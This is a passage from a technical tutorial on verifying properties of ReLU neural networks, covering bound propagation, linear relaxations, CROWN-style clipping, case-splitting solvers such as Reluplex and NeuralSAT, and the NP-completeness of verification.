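- b̂ = −x₁ − x₂ lies in [−4, 4]
- a and b lie in [0, 4]
- y = −a − b lies in [−8, 0]

The interval for y includes values below −5, so the forward pass does not prove the property. But it has not used the negated property, y ≤ −5. Adding that constraint cuts the domain of y to [−8, −5], and the solver can now work back towards the inputs:

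1. Since a + b must be at least 5 and neither can exceed 4, both a and b are at least 1.
2. Both ReLUs have positive outputs, so â ≥ 1 and b̂ ≥ 1.
3. From x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and the upper bound of 2 on each input, x₁ and x₂ are at least −1.
4. From −x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 and this new lower bound, x₁ and x₂ are at most 0.
5. Going forwards again, â = x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. But step 2 requires â ≥ 1, so its domain is empty.

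The problem is UNSAT and the property holds. The solver never had to decide whether either ReLU was on or off.

One sweep, from the output to the inputs and forwards again, was enough because −5 is well below the smallest value y can take, which is −4. Closer thresholds take longer:

| Negated property | Sweeps until a domain is empty |
|---|---|
| y ≤ −5 | 1 |
| y ≤ −4.5 | 2 |
| y ≤ −4.1 | 3 |
| y ≤ −4.01 | 5 |
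| y ≤ −4.001 | 6 |
| y ≤ −4 | never |

For y ≤ −4.5, the first sweep leaves x₁ and x₂ between −1.5 and 1, which lowers the upper bound of a to 2 and that of b to 3. Since a + b must be at least 4.5, a must be at least 1.5 and b at least 2.5, and the second sweep ends in a contradiction. Each additional sweep lets propagation refute thresholds about four times closer to −4. With the threshold at −4, the problem is SAT, for instance at x₁ = x₂ = 2, so sound propagators cannot empty any domain.

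### Domains that survive

*Finding solutions by finding inconsistencies* (Ziat, Pelleau et al., 2018) describes propagators as dividing the search space into a part that the solver can discard and a part that may contain solutions. As the two-colour map showed, a problem can be UNSAT even when propagation empties no domain. A small change to the running example shows how this can happen with propagation on intervals.

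Let the second neuron compute the same sum as the first, b̂ = x₁ + x₂, and let the output be y = a − b. The activations are always equal, so y is always 0 and the claim y < 1 holds. With the negated property y ≥ 1, propagation finds that a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 3, raises the lower bound of both inputs to −1, and then stops with both inputs in [−1, 2], â in [1, 4] and b̂ in [−2, 3]. Every remaining bound has support on every constraint, yet there is no solution. Propagation misses this because each propagator uses only its own constraint, and none of them compares â with b̂.

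Solvers settle such cases by splitting the problem into smaller ones and propagating in each. JET does this with plain intervals and both directions of propagation. Tsao and Talbot tried it on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a set of competition benchmarks with small networks, with five minutes for each. JET answered two, both SAT, and ran out of time on the other seven, so it proved no property. Nine problems are too few to rank solvers. Tsao and Talbot name imprecise intervals as a likely cause of the timeouts. They also point to the way JET breaks long sums into constraints on three variables, which adds many intermediate variables.

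### What intervals forget

In the running example, y could reach its forward bound of −8 only if a and b were both 4 at the same input. That is impossible because b̂ is always −â. The interval [−4, 4] is correct for each of the sums â and b̂, but separate intervals can't represent this relation between them.

The loss of precision grows with depth. Suppose one layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, which equal x₁ and x₂. If the inputs lie in [−1, 1], then u and v lie in [−2, 2], and propagation gives [−2, 2] for both outputs as well. After ten such pairs of layers, which still return the original inputs, the computed intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

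One can avoid this by bounding each neuron with a linear function of earlier variables instead of two numbers. Terms that come from the same input can then cancel. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need an approximation.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose â lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from the point (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces this bent line with the triangle that has those three points as its corners:

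- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ â
- a ≤ u(â − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality keeps a on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the running example, with l = −4 and u = 4, the inequality is a ≤ ½â + 2. The triangle contains the whole graph, so it keeps every true solution, but it also admits false ones, such as a = 2 at â = 0.

The same line follows from the mixed-integer encoding in the previous section, which had a ≤ 4z and a ≤ â + 4(1 − z). If z may be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1, adding the two inequalities eliminates z and leaves 2a ≤ â + 4, or a ≤ ½â + 2.

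For the output of the running example, this gives:

a + b ≤ (½â + 2) + (½b̂ + 2) = ½(â + b̂) + 4 = 4

The sums cancel because b̂ = −â, so y ≥ −4, which is the exact minimum. This one calculation proves every claim that took several sweeps in the table above.

This exactness is unusual. At â = 0, the triangle allows a to be as large as −lu/(u − l), which is 2 for the interval [−4, 4] but only 0.5 for [−1, 1]. Tighter bounds on the weighted sum therefore tighten the relaxation. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU outputs either 0 or â and needs no relaxation. Verification papers call such a neuron stable and the others unstable.

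### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and DeepPoly are fast methods for carrying such linear bounds through a whole network. They keep the upper line of the triangle but only one lower line, a ≥ αâ, where α is some number between 0 and 1. The choices α = 0 and α = 1 are the two lower sides of the triangle. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, set out the steps of CROWN, which are as follows for a lower bound on the output:

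1. Find a lower and an upper bound for every weighted sum. For the first layer, interval arithmetic gives them exactly. For later layers, apply the steps below to each neuron in turn, treating it as if it were the output.
2. Write the output as a linear expression in the last layer's activations.
3. Replace each activation with a line. Where its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and where it is negative, use the upper line, so that the result can only be smaller than the true output.
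4. Replace each weighted sum with its formula in terms of the previous layer, and collect terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the inputs remain.
6. Minimise the resulting linear function by putting each input at its lower end if its coefficient is positive and at its upper end if it is negative.

An upper bound uses the opposite lines. The computation consists only of matrix multiplications and additions, which graphics processors do quickly and for many problems at once.

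Zhou and colleagues work through a network with x₁ in [−1, 2], x₂ in [−2, 1] and output f = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), where z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7. The property is f ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic puts z₁ in [−2, 22] and z₂ in [−13, 5]. The first activation has a positive coefficient, so it takes the lower line, here with α = 1. The second takes the upper line:

f ≥ z₁ − (5/18)(z₂ + 13) = (−7x₁ − 121x₂ + 78)/18

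Both coefficients are negative, so the minimum is at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, and the bound is −19/6, or about −3.17. Plain intervals would have given −5. The true minimum is −1, at the same input, so the property is false. But neither a lower bound below zero nor a domain that is still nonempty after propagation is enough to settle whether the property holds.

The slope α can differ from neuron to neuron, and every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A verifier can therefore use gradient methods to find slopes that give a better bound, and the result is sound even if the search stops early. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes.

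### A linear program for each neuron

A slower method keeps all three sides of every triangle. Ehlers starts from interval bounds, collects the triangles and the network's linear equations into one linear program, and adds the constraints that a counterexample must satisfy. The method then minimises and maximises each variable in the network subject to all those constraints. The new bounds give narrower triangles, and the process can start again.

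This settles the example with two identical neurons, which interval propagation could not settle. Both neurons have the same sum, s = x₁ + x₂. A counterexample to the claim that y < 1 needs a − b ≥ 1.

1. At first s lies in [−4, 4], so a ≤ ½s + 2. Since b ≥ 0, a counterexample needs ½s + 2 ≥ 1, which gives s ≥ −2. Since b ≥ s, it also needs ½s + 2 − s ≥ 1, which gives s ≤ 2.
2. With s in [−2, 2], the upper line drops to a ≤ ½s + 1. The same two arguments now give s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0.
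3. With s = 0, both activations are 0 and a − b cannot be 1. The problem is UNSAT.

Without the negated property, the triangles would have given only y ≤ 2, and repeating the propagation would not have tightened that bound. Adding the negated property restricted the sums to values they could take if a counterexample existed.

Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron. A network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, which Zhou and colleagues use as an example, would need 12,488 per round. According to Zhou and colleagues, verifiers based on linear bound propagation mostly compute the bounds of hidden neurons once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the bound on the output.

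### Using the output constraint at lower cost

Researchers have since looked for ways to carry information from the output back into the network with less computation. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) bound the set of inputs that can lead to a given set of outputs, using a graphics processor and no linear programming solver. The method of Zhou and colleagues, now part of α,β-CROWN, reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed.

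In their example, the verifier already has the bound f ≥ (−7x₁ − 121x₂ + 78)/18. A counterexample has f < 0, so it must also make the right-hand side negative, which means 7x₁ + 121x₂ > 78. Since x₁ is at most 2, x₂ must be above 64/121, or about 0.53. This shrinks the interval for x₂ from [−2, 1] to roughly [0.53, 1] and removes 84 per cent of the input region. Recomputing the linear bound on the remaining region raises the lower bound on f from −3.17 to −2.

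Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves the constraint for that input. The result is the smallest box containing the points that satisfy the constraint. Repeating only step 6 of the procedure above over this smaller box then gives new bounds for all the hidden neurons. In one illustration, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for rerunning the whole procedure.

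Even after clipping, a box can contain inputs that violate the constraint used to shrink it. In the same example, the verifier can divide the problem into cases by splitting on the sign of the weighted sum z₁. For the case z₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [5/7, 1]. This is enough to show that z₂ is negative, but the box still includes the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5/7, where z₁ = 2 violates the constraint. The lower bound on f is −2, so this case remains open.

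Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to the bound of each neuron and leaves the box unchanged. To find the largest z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 when x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0, the method starts at the best corner of the original box, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, where z₂ is 5. The left side of the constraint is 22 there and must fall to 0. Raising x₂ by one unit lowers the left side by 7 and z₂ by only 1, so the method first raises x₂ to its upper limit of 1. This brings the left side down to 1. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 then brings it to 0 and lowers z₂ by 5. The exact maximum is z₂ = −3. Both ReLUs are therefore off whenever z₁ ≤ 0, so f is 0 and the property holds in this case. The counterexample at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 lies in the other case, where z₁ is positive.

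With one constraint, the method only has to sort the inputs by how much changing each one worsens the objective per unit of constraint violation removed, as one would fill a knapsack by choosing the goods worth most per kilogram. With several constraints, it handles them in turn and gives a valid bound that may not be the tightest. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the commercial solver Gurobi on one hard ACAS Xu problem. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per call, with an average error of 0.00085 in the bounds, while Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds to solve the linear programs fully.

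They then counted how many subproblems α,β-CROWN had to examine with and without clipping. The lsnc benchmark consists of neural controllers, and the nn4sys networks estimate quantities inside computer systems. In this table, relaxed clipping runs after each split, so that the constraints found for the whole subproblem are applied to both halves.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Reduction, relaxed | Reduction, complete | Seconds: none / relaxed / complete |
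|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 53.3% | 96.3% | 115 / 98 / 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 64.2% | 78.6% | 281 / 150 / 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 48.2% | 51.8% | 1,581 / 1,166 / 2,846 |

Reducing the number of subproblems did not always save time. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems but saved only 27 per cent of the running time, because each remaining one took more work. On nn4sys, it made the verifier slower than it was without clipping. The verifier could already solve most of the problems in these benchmarks without clipping, and adding it solved one more problem on ACAS Xu and none on lsnc or nn4sys.

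The extra work helps more on problems that the verifier could not finish before. In a stability test for a neural controller of a two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours and complete clipping in about 22. On a larger version of the test, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

Image networks have many more hidden neurons, so the verifier has to choose which ones to apply complete clipping to. On one small image classifier, applying it to 20 neurons per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and increased the number of images verified from 84 to 86, with almost no change in time (4.20 seconds without clipping, 4.24 with it). Applying it to every neuron reduced the subproblems to 1,882 but nearly doubled the time, to 8.23 seconds, and one previously verified image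 timed out.

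## Searching when propagation does not settle the question

When propagation stops and every domain still has values in it, a solver has to divide the problem into cases and work on each one separately. Constraint programmers call this branch-and-prune. The solver keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case off the list and propagate. If a domain becomes empty, discard the case.
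2. Otherwise, choose an input that belongs to the case and run the network on it. If the output breaks the property, stop and return SAT.
3. Otherwise, branch: split the case into smaller ones that together cover it, and add them to the list.
4. Return UNSAT once the list is empty.

An UNSAT answer is valid only if the cases cover the whole problem, since a counterexample could lie in any part the solver left out. Step 2 never helps to prove a property, but it can end the search early when the property is false. Bunel and colleagues test random inputs and the input at which the relaxed problem reached its minimum. Many verifiers also look for a counterexample before the search begins, by following the network's gradient towards outputs that violate the property.

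### Splitting the inputs

The running example has inputs in [−2, 2] and output y = −a − b, and the property is y > −5. Propagating backwards from the negated property proved the property without branching. A solver that only computes intervals forwards has to branch, for example by halving one input's interval.

| Case | Interval for â | Interval for b̂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | [−4, 4] | [−4, 4] | −8 |
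| x₁ ≤ 0 | [−4, 2] | [−2, 4] | −6 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | [−2, 4] | [−4, 2] | −6 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | [−4, 0] | [0, 4] | −4 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | −4 |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | −4 |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] | −4 |

All four of the smallest cases have a lower bound above −5, so the search proves the property with seven cases. A smaller box limits how large the two sums can be at the same time. Here the bound reaches the true minimum, so the same seven cases prove the property for every threshold below −4. This includes y > −4.001, which backward propagation took six sweeps to prove.

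### Splitting on a ReLU

The other way to branch is to fix a ReLU as off (â ≤ 0 and a = 0) or on (â ≥ 0 and a = â). Either choice makes the ReLU linear, so it needs no relaxation.

The running example shows the effect if we add a second output, w = a − q, where q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and ask whether w can reach 2. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4. The triangle relaxation allows a to be as large as ½s + 2 and requires q to be at least 0 and at least s − 1. The largest w under these conditions is 2.5, at s = 1. This solution is false because the real network gives a = 1 and q = 0 for x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, so w is only 1.

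Splitting on the sign of â, which equals s, gives two cases:

- If s ≤ 0, then a = 0. Since q cannot be negative, w is at most 0.
- If s ≥ 0, then a = s. Since q is at least 0 and at least s − 1, w is at most 1.

Neither case reaches 2, so the query is UNSAT, and the solver never had to split on q. Splitting on q instead would have left the bound at 2.5 in both cases, unless the solver also recomputed the bounds on â.

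### Which split to make

Input splitting is simple, and each cut tightens the bounds in every layer. Bunel and colleagues point out that a ReLU split may not tighten the bounds in the layers before that ReLU. Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs. On 188 problems from ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, their best input-splitting method solved 98.4 per cent within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3 per cent in two hours. Reluplex was at a disadvantage because it ran on a linear programming solver that was probably slower. Splitting ReLUs instead of inputs made little difference on these networks. The gains came mainly from recomputing the bounds in each case and from choosing which input to cut by estimating how much each cut would help.

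Input splitting becomes impractical for images. Halving the interval of each of 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and comparing the possible cuts takes longer as the number of inputs grows. For such networks, Bunel and colleagues score every unstable ReLU in a single backward pass. The score estimates how much that ReLU's relaxation loosens the output bound. In the example above, a scores 2 and q scores 0.625, so the method splits on a, which is the split that settled the query.

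Verifiers often use both input splitting and neuron splitting. According to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT splits the inputs of smaller networks and the ReLUs of larger ones, while CORA splits inputs and neurons together.

ReLU splitting always finishes, because n unstable ReLUs have at most 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and each combination leaves a linear program. Input splitting with intervals may never finish. For example, the two identical neurons from the previous section have a difference a − b that is always 0. But in any box where their shared sum can be positive, however small the box, interval arithmetic gives a − b a positive upper bound, so input splitting cannot rule out a − b > 0. Splitting on the two ReLUs leaves four linear programs, all of which show that a − b is 0.

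### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex keeps a value for every variable throughout the search. These values may break some constraints, which Reluplex repairs one at a time. It repairs linear constraints first, using the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs. If no values satisfy the linear constraints, the case is UNSAT. Otherwise, it repairs a ReLU whose input and output don't match. This may break a linear constraint again, so the same repairs can repeat endlessly. To prevent this, Reluplex splits on a ReLU that it has repaired too many times.

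Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps on the running example:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | â | a | b̂ | b | y | Constraints still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≤ −5 |
| Repair the linear constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 | both ReLUs |
| Repair the ReLU for b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 | b̂ = −x₁ − x₂, and the ReLU for a |
| Repair the linear constraints | −2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 | the ReLU for a |

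Only the ReLU for a is still violated, since its input â is −4 and its output is 1. If Reluplex raises â to 1 to match, the linear constraints require x₁ + x₂ = 1 and b̂ = −1, so b = 4 no longer matches its input. Repairing b then violates the ReLU for a again.

Splitting on whether a is on or off resolves the circularity, because both cases are UNSAT. If a is off, then a = 0 and b would have to be at least 5, but b cannot exceed 4. If a is on, then â ≥ 0, so b̂ ≤ 0 and b = 0, and a would have to be at least 5, which is also impossible.

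Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes Marabou's main additions as bound computations that cover a whole region of inputs at once, and an option to split the input region into separate problems. Splitting the region helps when a network has five inputs, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

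Other tools use Marabou inside a search that refines a simplified network instead of splitting cases. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network cannot exceed a threshold, neither can the original. In the paper's example, the input x lies between 20 and 21, and the question is whether the output can exceed 800. At x = 20 the merged network gives 1,400 but the original gives 680, so x = 20 is not a real counterexample. The tool then splits some of the merged neurons apart and repeats the check. If it repeats this many times, the process can take longer than verifying the original network directly.

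### Learning from failed cases

A plain case split does not record why a case failed, so the search can fail again elsewhere for the same reason. Boolean satisfiability solvers prevent this by adding the reason as a new clause. The DPLL(T) method extends such a solver to a theory T, here linear arithmetic. DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the Boolean search.

Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT on this method. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable that is true if the ReLU is on. The Boolean part of the solver chooses values for these variables, and the arithmetic part checks whether the choices so far are compatible with the network and the negated property. Their example has x₁ in [−1, 1], x₂ in [−2, 2] and these neurons:

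- h₁ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₂ − h₁ − 1

The property is y ≤ 0, so the solver looks for y > 0.

1. Since h₂ is at most 2 and h₁ is at least 0, y is at most 1. A counterexample is still possible.
2. NeuralSAT tries turning the second ReLU off. Then h₂ = 0 and y is at most −1, which is a conflict. The only choice so far caused it, so the solver learns the clause "the second ReLU is on".
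3. The clause takes effect at once, and x₁ + x₂ must exceed 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be positive. The weighted sum of the first ReLU is therefore at least 0.5, so that ReLU is on too.
4. With both ReLUs on, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another conflict, and there is no choice left to undo, so the problem is UNSAT.

In larger problems, a conflict usually follows from several choices, and the solver has to work out which of them mattered. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with five neurons and four clauses, which amount to the following rules:

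- If neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is on.
- If neuron 1 is on and neuron 5 is off, neuron 3 is on.
- If neuron 2 is on, neuron 4 is on.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both on.

Suppose the solver chose "neuron 5 is off" as its third decision, made two unrelated decisions, and then chose "neuron 1 is on" as its sixth. The rules turn on neurons 2, 4 and 3, which breaks the last rule. Neuron 1 turned on neuron 2, which turned on neuron 4, and neuron 3 turned on because neuron 1 was on and neuron 5 was off. The solver therefore learns the clause "neuron 1 is off, or neuron 5 is on". It returns to its third decision and discards everything after it, and the new clause immediately forces neuron 1 off. Without the clause, a solver could reach the same conflict under every combination of the unrelated decisions.

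Learned clauses are true of the whole problem, so NeuralSAT can also keep them when it abandons a search that is going badly and starts again in a different order. On 60 hard image-classification problems, allowing up to three restarts raised the number it solved from 38 to 58. Both versions learned clauses, so this experiment doesn't show how the solver would do without them. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 60 without clause learning.

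Duong and colleagues argue that the benefit should grow with the size of the network. In their largest problem, with 62,464 neurons, learned clauses involved 16 neurons on average. A clause of that length rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, but this is only one in 65,536 of the total, so a solver needs many clauses or very short ones to make much progress.

Accounts differ on how new this was. Bunel and colleagues report that both Reluplex and Planet, Ehlers's solver based on the triangle relaxation, already analysed conflicts to find infeasible combinations of splits. Duong and colleagues argue that these solvers lost most of the benefit because they handled the on-or-off choices in the arithmetic part, where the Boolean search could not learn from them.

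### Mixed-integer solvers and α,β-CROWN

A mixed-integer solver makes the same ReLU splits using its variable z (0 for off, 1 for on). It first lets z take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program. In the query about w, the false solution with a = 2.5 and s = 1 has z = 0.625. Since this value is neither 0 nor 1, the solver hasn't found a real solution yet, so it branches into z = 0 and z = 1.

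These solvers also add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every true solution satisfies but some false ones do not. A learned clause can serve as one. For example, "neuron 1 is off, or neuron 5 is on" becomes z₁ ≤ z₅, which also excludes fractional values such as z₁ = 0.8 and z₅ = 0.3.

The time each linear program takes limits this approach. On an image network with 4,804 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues needed more than two seconds per program, which allows fewer than 1,800 programs an hour. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, mostly replaces linear programs with linear bound propagation, which a graphics processor can run on many cases at once. Each bound may be looser than the linear program's, but the verifier can examine far more cases in the same time.

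Linear bound propagation has no direct way to use the condition that a split adds, such as "this weighted sum is at most 0". The β in the verifier's name refers to multipliers that bring such conditions into the bound. In an example from the previous section, x₁ lies in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and the aim is to find the largest value of z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 in the case where x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Without the condition, the bound is 5. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β times the left side of the condition can only raise the value in this case, so

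z₂ ≤ 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 − β(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6).

With β = 5, the terms in x₁ cancel and the right side becomes 34x₂ − 37. This is at most −3, which is the exact maximum that complete clipping found. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β with gradient methods, as it does with the slopes α, and stop at any time.

The verifier uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks and adds cutting planes to its bound propagation, according to the developers' description reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). This combination shows how far the solver families have merged.

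### Why the problem is NP-complete

All of these solvers can take exponential time. A better search is unlikely to remove that risk for every network, because a verifier for ReLU networks can solve any Boolean satisfiability problem once the formula is converted into a network.

The two-colour map from the first section shows how. Let each region's variable be 1 for red and 0 for blue. "A and B differ" is the same as two clauses, "A or B" and "not A, or not B", so the three borders give six clauses. Each clause becomes one ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

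- For "A or B", the ReLU is max(0, 1 − A − B).
- For "not A, or not B", it is max(0, A + B − 1).

The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the six ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Clauses with three variables work the same way, so "A, or B, or not C" becomes max(0, C − A − B).

This is not enough, because the network's inputs are real numbers. At A = B = C = ½, all six ReLUs are 0 and y₁ = 1, so the solver would return SAT for a map that has no two-colouring. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that the inputs must be 0 or 1, which an input region made of intervals cannot express.

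The network therefore has to penalise other values. One suitable penalty is

p(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

The penalty for an input x equals x for x between 0 and ½, and 1 − x for x between ½ and 1. Within that range, it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The second output, y₂, adds up the penalties for A, B and C, and the query requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. At A = B = C = ½, y₂ is 1.5, which rules out the false solution. The query is now equivalent to the original puzzle, and it is UNSAT. The network has three inputs and 12 ReLUs in one hidden layer.

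Writing this network takes about as long as writing the formula, so a fast verifier could also quickly solve Boolean formulas with three variables per clause, a standard NP-complete problem. Verification is also no harder than the NP-complete problems. If a counterexample exists, a list of which ReLUs are on is enough for a single linear program to confirm it. There is no known type of proof for an UNSAT answer that is always short.

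The first proof of this result appeared with Reluplex. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of that proof, so the result still holds.

The same construction is useful for testing verifiers, because the correct answers are known in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas, which according to Kaulen and colleagues have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v ReLUs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes 96 SAT ReLU problems, half safe and half unsafe, in a benchmark for general software verifiers.

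### Which restrictions help

Trained networks don't look like encoded formulas, so researchers have asked whether simpler kinds of network are easier to verify. Verification remains NP-hard under most of the restrictions they have tried. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks in which every ReLU receives at most one nonzero input.

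Making the network narrow doesn't seem to help either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a Boolean assignment as a single base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. A network with one input and at most three neurons per layer can extract the digits one by one and check the clauses. This reduction only considers inputs of that form, whereas an ordinary property covers a whole interval.

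Having few ReLUs makes a network easier to verify. With none, verification is a linear program, and each unstable ReLU at most doubles the number of linear programs to solve. Training a network to have more stable ReLUs therefore also helps.

Search is also easier when the network has few inputs. A hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. With two inputs, however, each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with one combination to check. With five inputs the limit is about 79 million, and it keeps growing quickly as inputs are added. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no algorithm can do much better than this kind of enumeration as the number of inputs grows, even if the weights are small and most of them are zero.

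The same paper suggests designing networks for verification, with input-convex networks as one example. The weights on their hidden neurons' outputs are never negative, which makes the network's output a convex function of its inputs. A linear program can then find the output's exact minimum, but finding the maximum can still be hard, so the restriction helps only with properties that depend on the minimum. In the running example, the sum a + b has this form, and its minimum, 0, is easy to find. The property y > −5 depends on the maximum of a + b, because y = −(a + b).

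### What completeness promises, and smooth activations

A complete verifier will eventually reach an answer, but there is no useful limit on how long it takes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so in the worst case the verifier must solve 2³⁰⁰ linear programs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Kaulen and colleagues report that the first attempts on this benchmark took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and if even a complete verifier runs out of time, it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

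The promise also depends on the ReLU having just two linear pieces. Some networks instead use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. No finite number of splits turns a sigmoid into straight lines. A verifier can still enclose the curve between two lines and split the interval where the lines fit badly. Halving a short interval reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter of its size, but the gap never disappears. GenBaB extends the case splits of α,β-CROWN to such functions.

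Repeated splitting is enough to prove a property that holds with some margin, if the verifier has time for enough splits. If the worst output lies exactly on the threshold, the splitting may never end. No one has proved unconditionally that an exact procedure exists for all questions that combine ordinary arithmetic with exponentials.

Solvers such as dReal avoid this by letting the user choose a small error, δ. The solver then returns one of two answers:

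- UNSAT means that the original problem has no solution.
- δ-SAT means that the problem has a solution once every constraint is loosened by δ.

The claim that σ(x) stays below 0.9 for x between −2 and 2 is true, because the maximum is σ(2), about 0.881. With δ = 0.001, a counterexample needs an output of at least 0.899, so the solver must return UNSAT. With δ = 0.02, an output of 0.88 is enough, and x = 2 qualifies. The solver may then return either UNSAT or δ-SAT, even though the claim is true. An UNSAT answer proves the claim whatever the value of δ. After a δ-SAT answer, the user can evaluate the function at the returned input to check whether it is a real counterexample, and if it isn't, try again with a smaller δ.

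## From a yes-or-no answer to the worst case: satisfiability and optimisation

An UNSAT answer for the running example proves that y never falls to −5, but it doesn't show how close y comes. The minimum is −4, and the answer would be the same if the minimum were −4.999 or −0.1. A SAT answer may not give the worst case either. If the query is whether y can be −3 or lower, a solver may return x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, where y is −3, even though y is lower at x₁ = x₂ = 2.

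Engineers often need to know the worst-case value rather than just get a yes-or-no answer. *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples from driving. One is how far the steering could turn by mistake if every pixel of the camera image may be off by 5 per cent, and the other is how close an obstacle can get before the controller turns the car.

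Solving a constraint optimisation problem gives such a number. This is a constraint satisfaction problem with an objective, a function that gives each solution a value, and the task is to find a solution with the lowest or highest value. In the running example, this means dropping the constraint y ≤ −5 and minimising y subject to the others. For the two-colour map, we can drop the border constraints and minimise the number of borders with the same colour on both sides. The minimum is 1, so the best colouring breaks only one of the dropped constraints.

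### The margin

The extra layer that Bunel and colleagues add to the network outputs y + 5, so the property y > −5 becomes y + 5 > 0. The margin is the minimum of y + 5 over the input region. In the running example, it is −4 + 5 = 1.

The property holds exactly when the margin is positive. If the margin is positive, every output is at least that large, so none breaks the property. Some input in the region always attains the margin, because a ReLU network is continuous and the region is closed and bounded. If the margin is zero or negative, that input is a counterexample. The size of the margin measures how much room is left before the property fails or, when the margin is negative, how badly it fails.

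When a property joins several conditions with "and", the new output is the smallest of several numbers. The cruise-control network should keep its acceleration y between −3 and 1, so its new output is the smaller of y + 3 and 1 − y. One can also minimise each number separately and take the smallest result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) defines robustness this way, with a separate minimum for each rival label.

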